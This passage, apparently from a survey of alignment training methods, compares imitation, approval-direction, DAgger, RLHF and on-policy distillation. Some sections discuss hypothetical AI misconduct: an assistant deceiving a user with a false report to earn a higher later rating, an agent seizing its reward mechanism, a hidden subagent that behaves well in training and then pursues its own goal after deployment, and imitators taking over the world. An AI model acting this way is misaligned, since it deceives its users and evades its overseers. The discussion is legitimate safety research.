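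The two designs also differ when the person knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose a kitchen robot can't tell a harmless mushroom from a poisonous lookalike that makes up 1% of the harvest, though the cook can. The cook uses the harmless ones and throws out the rest, so a mimic uses 99% of all mushrooms, including 99% of the poisonous ones. If the cook rates every right choice 1 and every wrong choice 0, approval-direction is slightly worse. Using a mushroom has an expected rating of 0.99 and throwing it out has 0.01, so the robot uses them all. If the cook instead rates wasting a harmless mushroom 0.995, throwing a mushroom out has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so the robot throws them all out. The cook can use ratings to show how bad each mistake is, which a record of the cook's correct choices doesn't show.

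Many researchers objected to approval-direction, arguing that goals are easier to learn than good decisions. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano replies by imagining an agent that has to please an alien overseer. The agent could watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what they value, and help them get it. Inferring goals is then one way to earn approval, and the agent can drop the inferred goals wherever it predicts that the overseer would object to the result of acting on them.

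Another objection is that such an agent's decisions are never better than the overseer's judgement. An approval-directed chess program would pass over a brilliant move that looked foolish to its overseer. Christiano's answer is to let the overseer consult another approval-directed system before rating. This works only if the overseer and that system together can evaluate what the agent does.

Approval-direction can also be described as imitating a person who deliberates at length before every act. The comparison is close when there are few options. When there are many, a person chooses among the handful that come to mind, while the agent can search through options that nobody would have thought of. This lets the agent be inventive, but it also removes the protection people get from habits of thought that mostly keep them to actions they understand. A search for the highest predicted rating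 can lead to actions well beyond what the person understands, where both the person's ratings and the predictions of them are least reliable.

Imitation can also go wrong, since people sometimes behave badly and predictions of what a person would do can be mistaken. But an agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating favours actions whose ratings it has overestimated, and an imitator has no similar tendency to select for its own errors.

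### Reinforcement learning as a tool for imitation

A method can use reinforcement learning and still be imitation. Christiano argues this in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* about a well-known form of inverse reinforcement learning that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. Christiano calls the expert demonstrator Hugh. Eva, a program, looks for a rule that distinguishes Hugh's behaviour from every strategy tried so far. Arthur, a reinforcement learner, then searches for a strategy that the rule would attribute to Hugh. Eva and Arthur take turns until Eva can find no such rule.

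Abbeel and Ng call Eva's rule a reward function. It is a weighted sum of measured features of the behaviour,

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the average of one feature, such as points per game. They assume that the true reward, which nobody has told the learner, is also a weighted sum of these features. If no choice of weights separates Arthur from Hugh, all their averages must be equal. Their true rewards are then equal too, whatever the true weights are. This guarantees that Arthur does as well as Hugh, and also that Arthur does no better.

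For example, suppose an expert player of a driving game averages 100 points and 8 honks of the horn. Arthur has found one strategy that averages 140 points and 2 honks, and another that averages 60 points and 14 honks. Using each for half of the games averages 100 points and 8 honks, so any weighted sum of points and honks is the same for this mix as for the expert. The mix is the method's target, even though the first strategy alone would earn 40 more points. Christiano concludes that the method reproduces every quirk of the expert that a weighted sum can measure, and never outperforms the expert. Someone could choose the 140-point strategy by hand, but that would add a judgement that points matter and honking doesn't.

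The method can also do much worse than the expert. If Hugh sometimes collects a star that Arthur can't learn to reach, Eva may learn to classify anyone who collects a star as human. Arthur then spends the game trying to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have matched Hugh's score without them. Christiano proposes that Hugh notice the rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to find a different rule.

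Christiano, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, develops this into a compromise between mimicry and approval. Approval suits weak systems that can't fool their overseer, and mimicry suits powerful ones that can imitate people successfully. Real systems may be able to manipulate someone but not to imitate them. In the compromise, Hugh always completes the task but tries to make Eva think Arthur did it, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Arthur can learn the task only if there is a way to do it that both can manage. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to cross the room. The advantage is that only Hugh is trying to get the task done, and training never rewards Arthur for consequences in the world.

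### Approval now and approval later

An agent that seeks approval could try to bring about a future in which people approve, or it could act in ways that people would approve of now. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, distinguishes these by where the judgement enters the agent's planning. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward each plan will bring and chooses the plan with the highest, so a plan to take over the reward mechanism can score highly. Designers can remove this incentive by scoring plans with the agent's current reward function, because changing the function later does not raise a plan's score under the current one. But if the function measures how much a person likes the outcome, a plan to manipulate the person still scores well. Approval-direction applies the person's judgement during planning, to each action the agent considers.

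Suppose an assistant has botched a project and can either report this honestly or write a persuasive false report. If the false report works, the user will later rate the assistant 10 out of 10, whereas the honest report would get a 4. But if asked today what the assistant should do, the same user gives the false report a 1 and the honest one an 8. An agent that maximises the later rating will deceive the user, while one that follows a model of the user's present judgement will report honestly. Similarly, people may take pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. They would like that person's praise, but they wouldn't usually lie to get it.

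RLHF fits neither description exactly. A reward model is a fixed model of past raters, so training does not reward the policy for planning to change anyone's mind later. But the raters read each answer before rating it. If a misleading answer convinces them, they approve it, and the reward model learns to predict the ratings of people who have already been misled.

Demski raises two problems for approval-direction. Systems that plan ahead have obvious advantages over ones that don't, and it isn't clear how far anyone can trust a learned model of human judgement. A model of a present-day person would also be bad at evaluating a plan based on ideas that person has never encountered.

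Demski's example of a system that learns what a bridge is from labelled examples shows the problem of trust more clearly. The system may conclude that "building a bridge" means whatever the labellers marked as building a bridge. That reading fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and fits better wherever a labeller made a mistake, so more labels of the same kind can't rule it out. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about invented examples, set in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The same ambiguity arises in a model of approval, which could learn either what people would endorse or what they happened to record.

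A training method called MONA applies part of this idea. In an interview with AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast, David Lindner agreed with a description of MONA in which the agent receives two rewards at each step. One is for what the step achieved, and is often zero while the agent is still planning. The other reflects how much sense people think the action makes in the long run. Training favours the action with the highest sum of the two at that step, so the foresight comes from the people who approve the action.

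### Whether a good imitator would be safe

The main attraction of mimicry, according to *Against mimicry*, is that a perfect mimic "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano adds that no real system offers quite this guarantee, since none can copy a person exactly. Elsewhere, Christiano argues that the difficulty with scaling up imitation methods is that they may stop working, not that they will become dangerous. If they stopped working, other methods would replace or supplement them.

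*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies the point to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people. They think regulators should restrict long-term planners and can safely treat imitators more lightly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty tying a policy to an imitator can fail as a safeguard, so language models trained by RLHF don't clearly qualify for the lighter treatment.

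Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer assume that something inside the imitator has its own aims. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible learner trained on their decisions should recover something like their planning, but probably not exactly. A person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the learner might infer a version of their planning without those limits. Krueger was unsure how much such errors mattered and allowed that they might be harmless.

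Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from unlimited planning. Even people who agonise over a paper for hours don't first seize the world's resources to make sure they finish it. Evidence of this sort builds up quickly. Suppose a person stops work at six in the evening 90% of the time, and an unlimited planner would do so 1% of the time. Ten evenings on which the person stops at six favour the human explanation by 90¹⁰ to 1, which would outweigh a very large advantage in simplicity for the unlimited-planner explanation. Cohen and Hutter add that a learner has to explain all its data, and that a theory in which people plan like humans in most contexts but without limit in a few is cumbersome.

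This reply is convincing for a learner that has finished weighing its evidence. A neural network may pass through cruder stages first, and could learn to plan in general before it learns the limits people put on their planning, so the calculation does not show that a half-trained imitator is safe.

Another objection adapts an argument that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. A network might contain a goal-directed part, or subagent, that knows it is in training. The subagent would make the network imitate well so that training left the subagent unchanged, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper's examples all involve reinforcement learning. They also doubt that an imitator's subagent would come to represent a world that lasts beyond the next training update, since its task only requires it to help produce one accurate prediction.

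Cohen and Hutter's other reply concerns what would happen to the subagent during training. To imitate well, the network must also contain a part that predicts what a person would do, and the subagent contributes only by letting that part's output through. Something constant could do the same, so they argue that training would tend to replace the subagent and use its parameters for something more useful. The case is harder if the subagent and the imitating part share parameters, but they still expect the subagent to deteriorate, much as a network trained to recognise both pictures and recordings gets worse at recordings if it then trains only on pictures. They say this argument isn't conclusive and depends on how future networks are built.

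Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raises two further objections. The first is that good prediction requires choices about what to compute, and the part of the system that makes these choices might seize outside resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that those choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model of their effects includes only effects within it. Yudkowsky also observes that a system able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. They reply that a planning routine only produces a plan. For example, a list of keystrokes for ordering computers has no effect until something types them.

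The remaining two are more exotic. In a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, a text predictor treats its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to do that, so an imitation of that author wouldn't produce a plan that works. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the theory that intelligent beings elsewhere had broadcast its data and would later slip in harmful errors. Cohen and Hutter reply that a theory without these beings is simpler and fits the data equally well.

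On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Cohen and Hutter raised an objection that does not depend on a hidden subagent. The reader argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before that point, and that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. The objector answered that the slow pace is also due to people's abilities, not their wishes. The objector still expected imitators to be safe, because they would be weak. Another reader pointed out that some people do want mass death, and that a good imitation of them would want it too.

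The objection about ability is hard to avoid because some supporters of imitation want imitators to exceed human limits. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, an online essay, proposes running a faithful simulation of a person faster as technology advances, in effect creating a superhuman safety researcher. Such a system would have human motives and superhuman abilities, a combination with no historical precedent.

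### Imitating someone who keeps learning

People also change as they learn, and this may be harder to imitate than anything they do on a given day. Suppose an imitator is trained on a reinforcement learner's play in the Atari game Breakout, from the learner's first random moves through a million rounds of improvement, and the imitator's parameters are then fixed. It may play as well as the learner did at any of those stages. But to keep improving as the learner would have, it would need to reproduce, with fixed parameters, what the learner did by changing its parameters millions of times.

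A predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by finding the learner's algorithm and running it. The argument is that a practical network can't. It might imitate a student before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between. Similarly, one could train an imitator on every stage of a self-taught chess program's rise to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then test whether it can continue to 3500 without further training. If the argument is right, it would stay near 2500.

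One reply is that language models can write notes to themselves and read them later, so they do not have to do all their learning in one pass through the network. Sceptics answer that notes help only a reader who understands them. Someone who does not know what a matrix is learns little from one page about eigenvectors, and a model with fixed parameters reads its notes as if for the first time whenever it produces a word. But a model might learn to write notes that it can use more easily, and it can store the results of earlier processing alongside the text. How much this helps is an open question.

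Another reply is that the argument applies to only one type of network. The transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a fixed number of steps in sequence for each word. A network with a large memory that it revised at every step could in principle carry out another system's learning inside that memory, and could acquire this ability by imitation. This weakens the claim that imitation itself is the problem, although training may fail to find a procedure that exists in principle.

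Experiments that train networks on other learners' histories are hard to interpret, because a network may learn the teacher's solutions without learning how the teacher found them. Similarly, a gamer who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat an opponent may win on the second try because they learned only the opponent's weak point. A better test would use recordings that stop well before the teacher's best performance and check whether the imitator goes on to exceed it.

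The dispute matters for the safety argument because Cohen and Hutter's reasoning would no longer cover an imitator if developers added a separate learning process to it. If people are kind to the ghosts when they play Pac-Man, a system that imitates them will be kind too, but further training on the score will soon end that. Supporters of imitation would prefer to extend the imitation so that the system learns the way people do. The success of current language models doesn't settle whether that is possible, because their training includes reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

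### Whether an imitator can surpass its teacher

Abbeel and Ng's learner can't beat its expert because it matches the expert's averages. Several other ways of learning from demonstrations don't have this limit, though people often assume that all imitation does.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that experts can use AI systems while they demonstrate, so that the next system imitates a person with an assistant. That system can then assist in the next round of demonstrations. Each imitator may perform worse than its own teacher and still far better than an unaided human. Christiano thinks the main problem with mimicry is that copying how someone achieves a goal is often harder than achieving it some other way.

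An imitator can also do better overall than any of its teachers just by copying their combined work. Suppose ten specialists each answer 95% of questions correctly in their own field and 40% in the other nine, for an average of 45.5% across all ten. If they write only about their own fields, a perfect clone of their pooled answers gets 95% in every field.

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one person to another. If 100 drivers' steering angles scatter independently around the best angle with a typical error of 5 degrees, their average has a typical error of half a degree. Separate answers can't be averaged, but a model can give the most common one instead. The writers in the three-answer example are correct 90% of the time, and a model that always gives their most common answer, A, is correct every time.

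Copying people fails when many of them share a mistake. If 55% of writers believe the same misconception and 45% know the truth, a model that copies them in proportion is right 45% of the time, and a model that gives the most common answer is always wrong. Averaging people's actions can also give a result worse than any of the actions. If half of drivers swerve left around a pothole and half swerve right, a model that averages their steering drives straight into it.

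Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general way to correct flawed demonstrations. It can treat a person's behaviour as sensible pursuit of a goal plus some noise, then pursue the same goal with better planning. *Learn policies or goals?* calls this intuitively appealing but says it remains to be seen whether it can work. The learner has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and a consistent mistake looks like part of the goal.

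Labelling each demonstration a success or a failure supplies some of the missing information. A learner that copies only the successful attempts can outperform the demonstrator, as in Qin and Springenberg's example of the two levers. With rankings, a learner can go beyond anything in the demonstrations. Suppose a robot carries full cups across a room at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and a person ranks the faster runs higher. A learner that fits a reward to this ranking may infer that faster is better and try going faster than 3 metres per second.

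Let the true value of a run at speed v be v − v²/8, because faster runs save time but spill more. The demonstrations, at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, are worth 0.88, 1.50 and 1.88. A run at 4 metres per second is worth 2.00, more than any of them. The ranking of the demonstrations correctly indicates that going faster than 3 would be an improvement, but it doesn't show at what speed to stop. If the robot can reach 8 metres per second, a policy that maximises the inferred reward will go at 8, where a run is worth nothing. A policy cloned from the same three runs would never have gone faster than 3.

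## The view that the dividing line is whose situations the data cover

The robot that carried cups at 8 metres per second went wrong at a speed nobody had demonstrated or judged. A rating that compared its fast run with the person's run at 3 metres per second would have exposed the problem, and so would a demonstration in which a person took the controls and slowed it down. Either would have given the learner data about a situation its own behaviour had produced.

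On a third view, the main distinction is between data about situations people got into themselves and data about situations the learner produced. Whether people act in those situations or judge them is secondary. This view groups RLHF comparisons of a chatbot's own answers with a driving instructor's corrections, and a ranking of laps that people drove with the laps themselves. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes the related claim that the source of the training states matters for language models.

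### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The classic method of this kind is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues designed as a remedy for compounding error. For a self-driving car it works as follows:

1. A person drives, and the learner clones a first policy from the recording.
2. The cloned policy drives, and the system records the situations it reaches, including ones a careful driver would never get into.
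3. The person labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The process repeats from step 2, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

In the early rounds the person can also control the car part of the time, because a poor policy gets into situations that a better one never will, and labels for those situations are wasted. Ross's team found that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best.

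They prove that after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε + a constant

Here J is the total cost of a run of T steps, and the constant does not grow with T. The error rate ε is the lowest that any single policy could achieve across the situations the successive policies visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If T is 100, ε is 1%, and the expert could recover from any slip in three bad steps, the bound is 3 plus the constant, compared with 100 for plain cloning at the same error rate. If a slip can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

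A DAgger label has the form of a demonstration, since it pairs a state with an expert's action and enters the same loss, but its function is to correct the learner. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, describes the expert as answering whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. The expert therefore approves the action by giving a matching label. A different label rejects the action and supplies a replacement, whereas a thumbs-down only rejects it.

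### How much the learner's situations add

The case for DAgger rested on the T² bound for cloning, but Foster and colleagues showed that long tasks hurt cloning less than that bound suggests. In their proof, they consider whole runs. The clone and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree. So if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whether the clone or the expert is acting. Demonstrations alone can therefore be used to estimate how often the clone will depart from the expert's behaviour in its own runs.

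With n demonstrations, that chance is at most a constant divided by n, however long the runs are. A run that goes wrong loses at most T, so the expected loss grows in proportion to T, not T². The older bound is still correct, but it holds the error per step fixed. A longer demonstration contains more labelled steps, which lowers the error per step if the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

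Foster's team also proves that under these conditions no method can do better in general, even if it can question the expert during training and the expert recovers easily from mistakes. They still expect questioning to help on particular problems. In one example, which they call somewhat contrived, the expert's first move is random and hard to copy but the second is simple. A clone has to learn the first move, whereas a learner using DAgger can make a poor first move and learn how the expert recovers from it. Questioning may also help in the more ordinary case where the learner's network can't represent the expert's policy. The main proofs assume that it can.

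The comparison also depends on the unit used to measure the expert's time. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so labelling all 100 states of a run counts the same as demonstrating 100 steps. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual states, so the learner can request a label for just one state per run. It proves that learning from these single labels can outperform cloning where mistakes are easy to recover from. Its experiments on simulated control tasks gave the same result, provided that labelling a state took only modestly more of the expert's time than demonstrating a step.

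The learner's situations matter more in unstable physical systems. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that no method limited to stored demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in such systems. It also proves that plain cloning avoids compounding error in more stable systems if the expert's data are spread widely enough. A demonstrator who deliberately strays off course may therefore provide some of the coverage that DAgger gets from the learner's own errors. This suggests that success depends on whether the data cover the situations the learner will meet, and that letting the learner produce those situations is a reliable way to ensure they do.

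### Takeovers, edits, messages and rankings

Much of the data people give to machines is neither a plain demonstration nor a plain rating. Four common kinds differ in their states, actions and choice sets:

| | State | Action | Choice set | Whose situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a car or robot | What the machine senses and what it is about to do | Letting it continue, or taking control and steering | Continuing, plus every movement the person could make | The learner's at first, then increasingly the person's |
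| Edit to a draft | The request and the model's draft | Revising the text or leaving it alone | The draft as it stands, plus every revision the user could make | The learner's |
| Follow-up message | The conversation, including the model's answer | Sending a message or leaving | Every message the user could send, plus leaving | The learner's |
| Ranking of demonstrations | A set of recorded human runs | Putting them in order | Every possible order | The person's |

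In a takeover, a person decides to intervene and then steers. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses both actions. Its system predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, about one second, and draws the path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes the controls for those ten steps.

The learner clones the person's steering. It also records, for the current state and each of the first few predicted ones, that the person prefers their own action to the car's. The person never faced the predicted states, so these comparisons are guesses. Predicting further ahead covers more of the dangerous states the car might enter, but the same correction is less likely to still be right. In the driving tests, predicting four steps ahead worked best.

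With real people supervising a simulated car for 10,000 steps, Cai and colleagues obtained these results in new driving scenes:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of stored human driving | 20,000 | 0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (imitates takeovers) | 5,200 | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Thrifty-DAgger (the car asks for help) | 3,200 | 45% |
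| Proxy Value Propagation (learns values from takeovers) | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |

The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. Every method that used the learner's situations beat cloning with far less human driving, though one beat it only narrowly. In further tests with a trained network standing in for the human, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% when it only cloned the takeovers and 4% when it only used the comparisons. This is evidence against treating the form of the signal as secondary, since the same kind of takeover gave very different results depending on how the learner used it. All the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that the expert's corrections are right.

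### One edit read three ways

An edit to a draft is even more open to interpretation. In this invented example, a user asks a model to announce a change of date, and the model writes "The meeting has been moved to Tuesday at three o'clock." The user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and sends it.

If the edit is treated as a demonstration, the state is the request and the action is the whole revised sentence. Suppose the model gives each of the nine unchanged words a probability of 0.9, and "Thursday" 0.05. The cloning loss is 9 × 0.11 + 3.00, or about 3.9, and three-quarters of it comes from the changed word. The rest comes from words the model chose and the user left alone. Cloning therefore treats a user who would have written "Now Thursday, 3pm" as having demonstrated a wordier style.

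If the edit is treated as a comparison, it shows that the user prefers the new sentence to the old one. The words before the day are the same in both sentences, so their probabilities cancel in the DPO loss, and the probabilities of the words after it nearly cancel. Training therefore raises the probability of "Thursday" relative to "Tuesday" but doesn't teach the model which wording the user likes. Training may not fix the mistake, however. Suppose "Tuesday" started at 80% and "Thursday" at 5%, and training takes them to 40% and 20%. The odds of "Thursday" over "Tuesday" have risen by a factor of eight, so at β = 1 the model predicts the user's preference with 89% confidence, but it still writes "Tuesday" twice as often.

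If the penalty equals the size of the edit, the draft scores −1 because the user changed one word. This score doesn't identify which word was wrong. The model can learn that "Thursday" removes the penalty only by trying it in another draft, which it does one time in twenty. Size is also a poor guide to importance, because changing "three o'clock" to "3 pm" would carry a penalty of 2 even though the time is the same. A developer could instead score every possible draft by its distance from the user's final text. The best draft would then be an exact copy of that text, so the training would amount to imitation with partial credit.

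All three readings use the same response to the learner's draft, so the third view groups them together. It also shows a similarity to DAgger, because the model reached the state "The meeting has been moved to" by itself and the expert labelled that state "Thursday". If the developer keeps the whole draft in the state and clones the revision, this produces yet another model, one that edits drafts.

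### Messages that correct, and rankings that don't

Follow-up messages are harder to use. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, gets one with walnuts, and replies that they are allergic to nuts. Cloning the reply trains a model to talk like a user. Treating it as a thumbs-down teaches the model that the recipe was bad, but the recipe was a reasonable answer to a question that didn't mention an allergy. A model trained this way might leave nuts out of everyone's cakes. The reply is better evidence about what the next answer should be, when the allergy is part of the state. If the user had mentioned the allergy at the start, the same reply would correct the first answer.

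Rankings of demonstrations are ratings, but they cover only what people did. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* introduces a method called LEOPARD that adds the learner's behaviour to the ranking. It treats each run as the person's choice from a set containing that run and everything ranked below it. Good demonstrations rank above all of the learner's own runs, and failed ones rank below them. For two demonstrations with scores of 2 and 1 and a learner's run with a score of 0, the probability of the ranking is

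[e² / (e² + e + 1)] × [e / (e + 1)] = 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

This would have stopped the cup-carrying robot from running at 8 metres per second, since that run would rank below every demonstration. It would also have counted against running at 4 metres per second, even though that was better than anything the person had shown. LEOPARD can learn at the same time from direct comparisons, which can correct such errors. In tests with simulated feedback, it outperformed the usual method of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons.

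Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two stages separate. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, clones a policy from stored demonstrations and draws a boundary around it that probably contains the expert's policy. It then runs pairs of policies from inside the boundary and asks a person which result is better. Four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the radius of the boundary. Over T rounds of comparison, with n demonstrations, the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows no faster than

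√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n × γ)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where γ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits a state. For T = 100, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 cuts the first term from 8.3 to 1.0 and the second to a tenth of its size.

If the demonstrator's policy is assumed to be the one people would rate most highly, the loss falls to zero with unlimited demonstrations, which would make the comparisons unnecessary. That assumption fails in the three-answer example, where the writers mostly gave A but the raters preferred C. A tight boundary around the writers' policy would have excluded the raters' favourite. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE lost less reward than either cloning or online preference learning alone.

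### What the forgetting experiments held constant

Experiments on language models can test more cleanly whether it matters whose outputs the data contain, because researchers can change the source of the answers while keeping the loss function the same. Most of these experiments measure catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task. They use answers from other models and rewards from programs, so they test the effect of training on the learner's own outputs but not the effect of a person responding to those outputs.

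In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same three-billion-parameter model on the same prompts with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using dozens of settings for each. Among models that reached similar accuracy on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all their old abilities, while those trained by SFT lost many of them.

The two methods differ in whose answers they use and in whether they learn from wrong answers, so Shenfeld's team separated the two factors on a set of science questions:

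| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Answers from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

The method in the top left cell amounts to SFT on the model's fresh answers that are correct. It behaved like full reinforcement learning, which supports the third view.

*RL's Razor*, however, explains forgetting by how far training moves the model from its starting policy. Suppose a network has to label an even digit with any even number, and it starts by answering "2" 40% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and odd numbers otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives 67% "2" and 33% "4", at a KL divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, from the starting policy. Always answering "4" is equally correct but has a divergence of 1.61. Reinforcement learning tends towards the correct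 policy nearest the starting one, while SFT moves towards the policy its labels specify, however distant. In a small network trained on a task like this, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models it accounted for 71%.

If distance is the cause, stored data should work just as well when they are close enough to the model. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the nearest correct labels for the small network and used them for SFT, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning.

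Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap in larger models. On an arithmetic task, SFT on a stronger model's correct answers raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its arithmetic score by 60.4 points without lowering its average on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler form of reinforcement learning produced smaller gains but equally little forgetting, so the details of the algorithm did not explain the gap either.

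Chen's team then varied when the model wrote the answers it was trained on. SFT on correct answers written before training still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for models learning to reason more briefly. With the same loss, newly generated answers shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy, while a fixed set shortened it less and reduced accuracy substantially.

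*RL's Razor* does not easily explain the result with old answers. Discarding a model's wrong answers gives the nearest correct policy, as in the digit example, so training on the remaining answers should cause little forgetting. One possible reason it didn't is that repeated training on a limited sample can move a model well past the distribution the sample came from. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning moved further than one trained by SFT but kept more of its old abilities. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, a small study, compared two models whose outputs had drifted equally far by another measure. The model trained on its own outputs had kept 95% of its old performance, and the other had kept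 83%.

The fit between the learner and its teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to fine-tune a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model lost far more of its earlier abilities than the smaller Qwen model did. On one difficult science test, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

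### Demonstrations applied to the model's own outputs

On-policy distillation is DAgger with a language model as the expert. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token. The student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to continue them.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to learn from demonstrations without a separate teacher. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration c added to its prompt, and the student sees only the question x. The student writes an answer, and training reduces

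KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c) )

This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), which uses the demonstration to score the student's own answers. If the demonstration raises a token's probability from 20% to 60%, the student gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, for writing that token. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's version as the model's own rewrite of the demonstration, which keeps the content but stays close to how the model already writes.

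On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the model alone solved 42% of the problems, and with the relevant demonstration in its prompt it solved all of them. The prompted model was also closer to the original model than one fine-tuned on the demonstrations, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. In another test, the models learned about natural disasters that happened after their original training. Models trained with SFT answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly, and those trained with self-distillation answered 89%. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, the figures were 80% and 98%.

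The difference was larger for a model that reasons at length before answering. When the demonstrations gave only short answers to medical questions, SFT reduced the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning by nearly a third. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT, and it did worse than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model because that model was not good enough at learning from an example in its prompt. Student models also sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text.

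Self-distillation is hard to classify under the third view. The demonstrator acted in their own situation and never saw the learner's answers, but the training covers the learner's situations because the model infers what the demonstration implies for them. RLHF does something similar when a reward model scores new answers that no rater has read. Both methods can therefore train on the learner's situations without a person having responded to them.

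To check whether the student's own answers were necessary, Shenfeld's team trained students on a fixed set of the same teacher's outputs. On the tool task, this worked better than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than self-distillation.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a broader comparison and found little benefit from training a model on its own answers. They distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families. They kept the teacher and the number of training steps fixed, and varied who wrote the answers, the order of the KL divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the answers and 73% when the teacher did. At the lower learning rate, scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points whoever wrote the answers. At five times that rate,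 they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The student's own answers consistently helped, however, with harder versions of an arithmetic task. Swamy's team also concluded that on-policy samples do not fully explain the success of preference training.

The two distillation experiments may have reached different results because only one gave the teacher information that the student lacked. Piskorz and colleagues gave the teacher and the student the same prompt. In self-distillation, the teacher is also given a demonstration, which the student doesn't get. This puts the student in the same position as the clone with the two boxes, and Ortega's remedy for that clone also had the learner act during training. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise state that learning from a teacher with privileged information requires on-policy training.

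## Is a judgement easier to learn than the behaviour it judges?

The equivalence theorems imply that RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy are equally flexible. In practice, training through a reward model usually works better. This is odd, because both methods learn about the raters only from the same comparisons, and the new answers the policy generates in RLHF add no human opinions. Swamy and colleagues point to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that going through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

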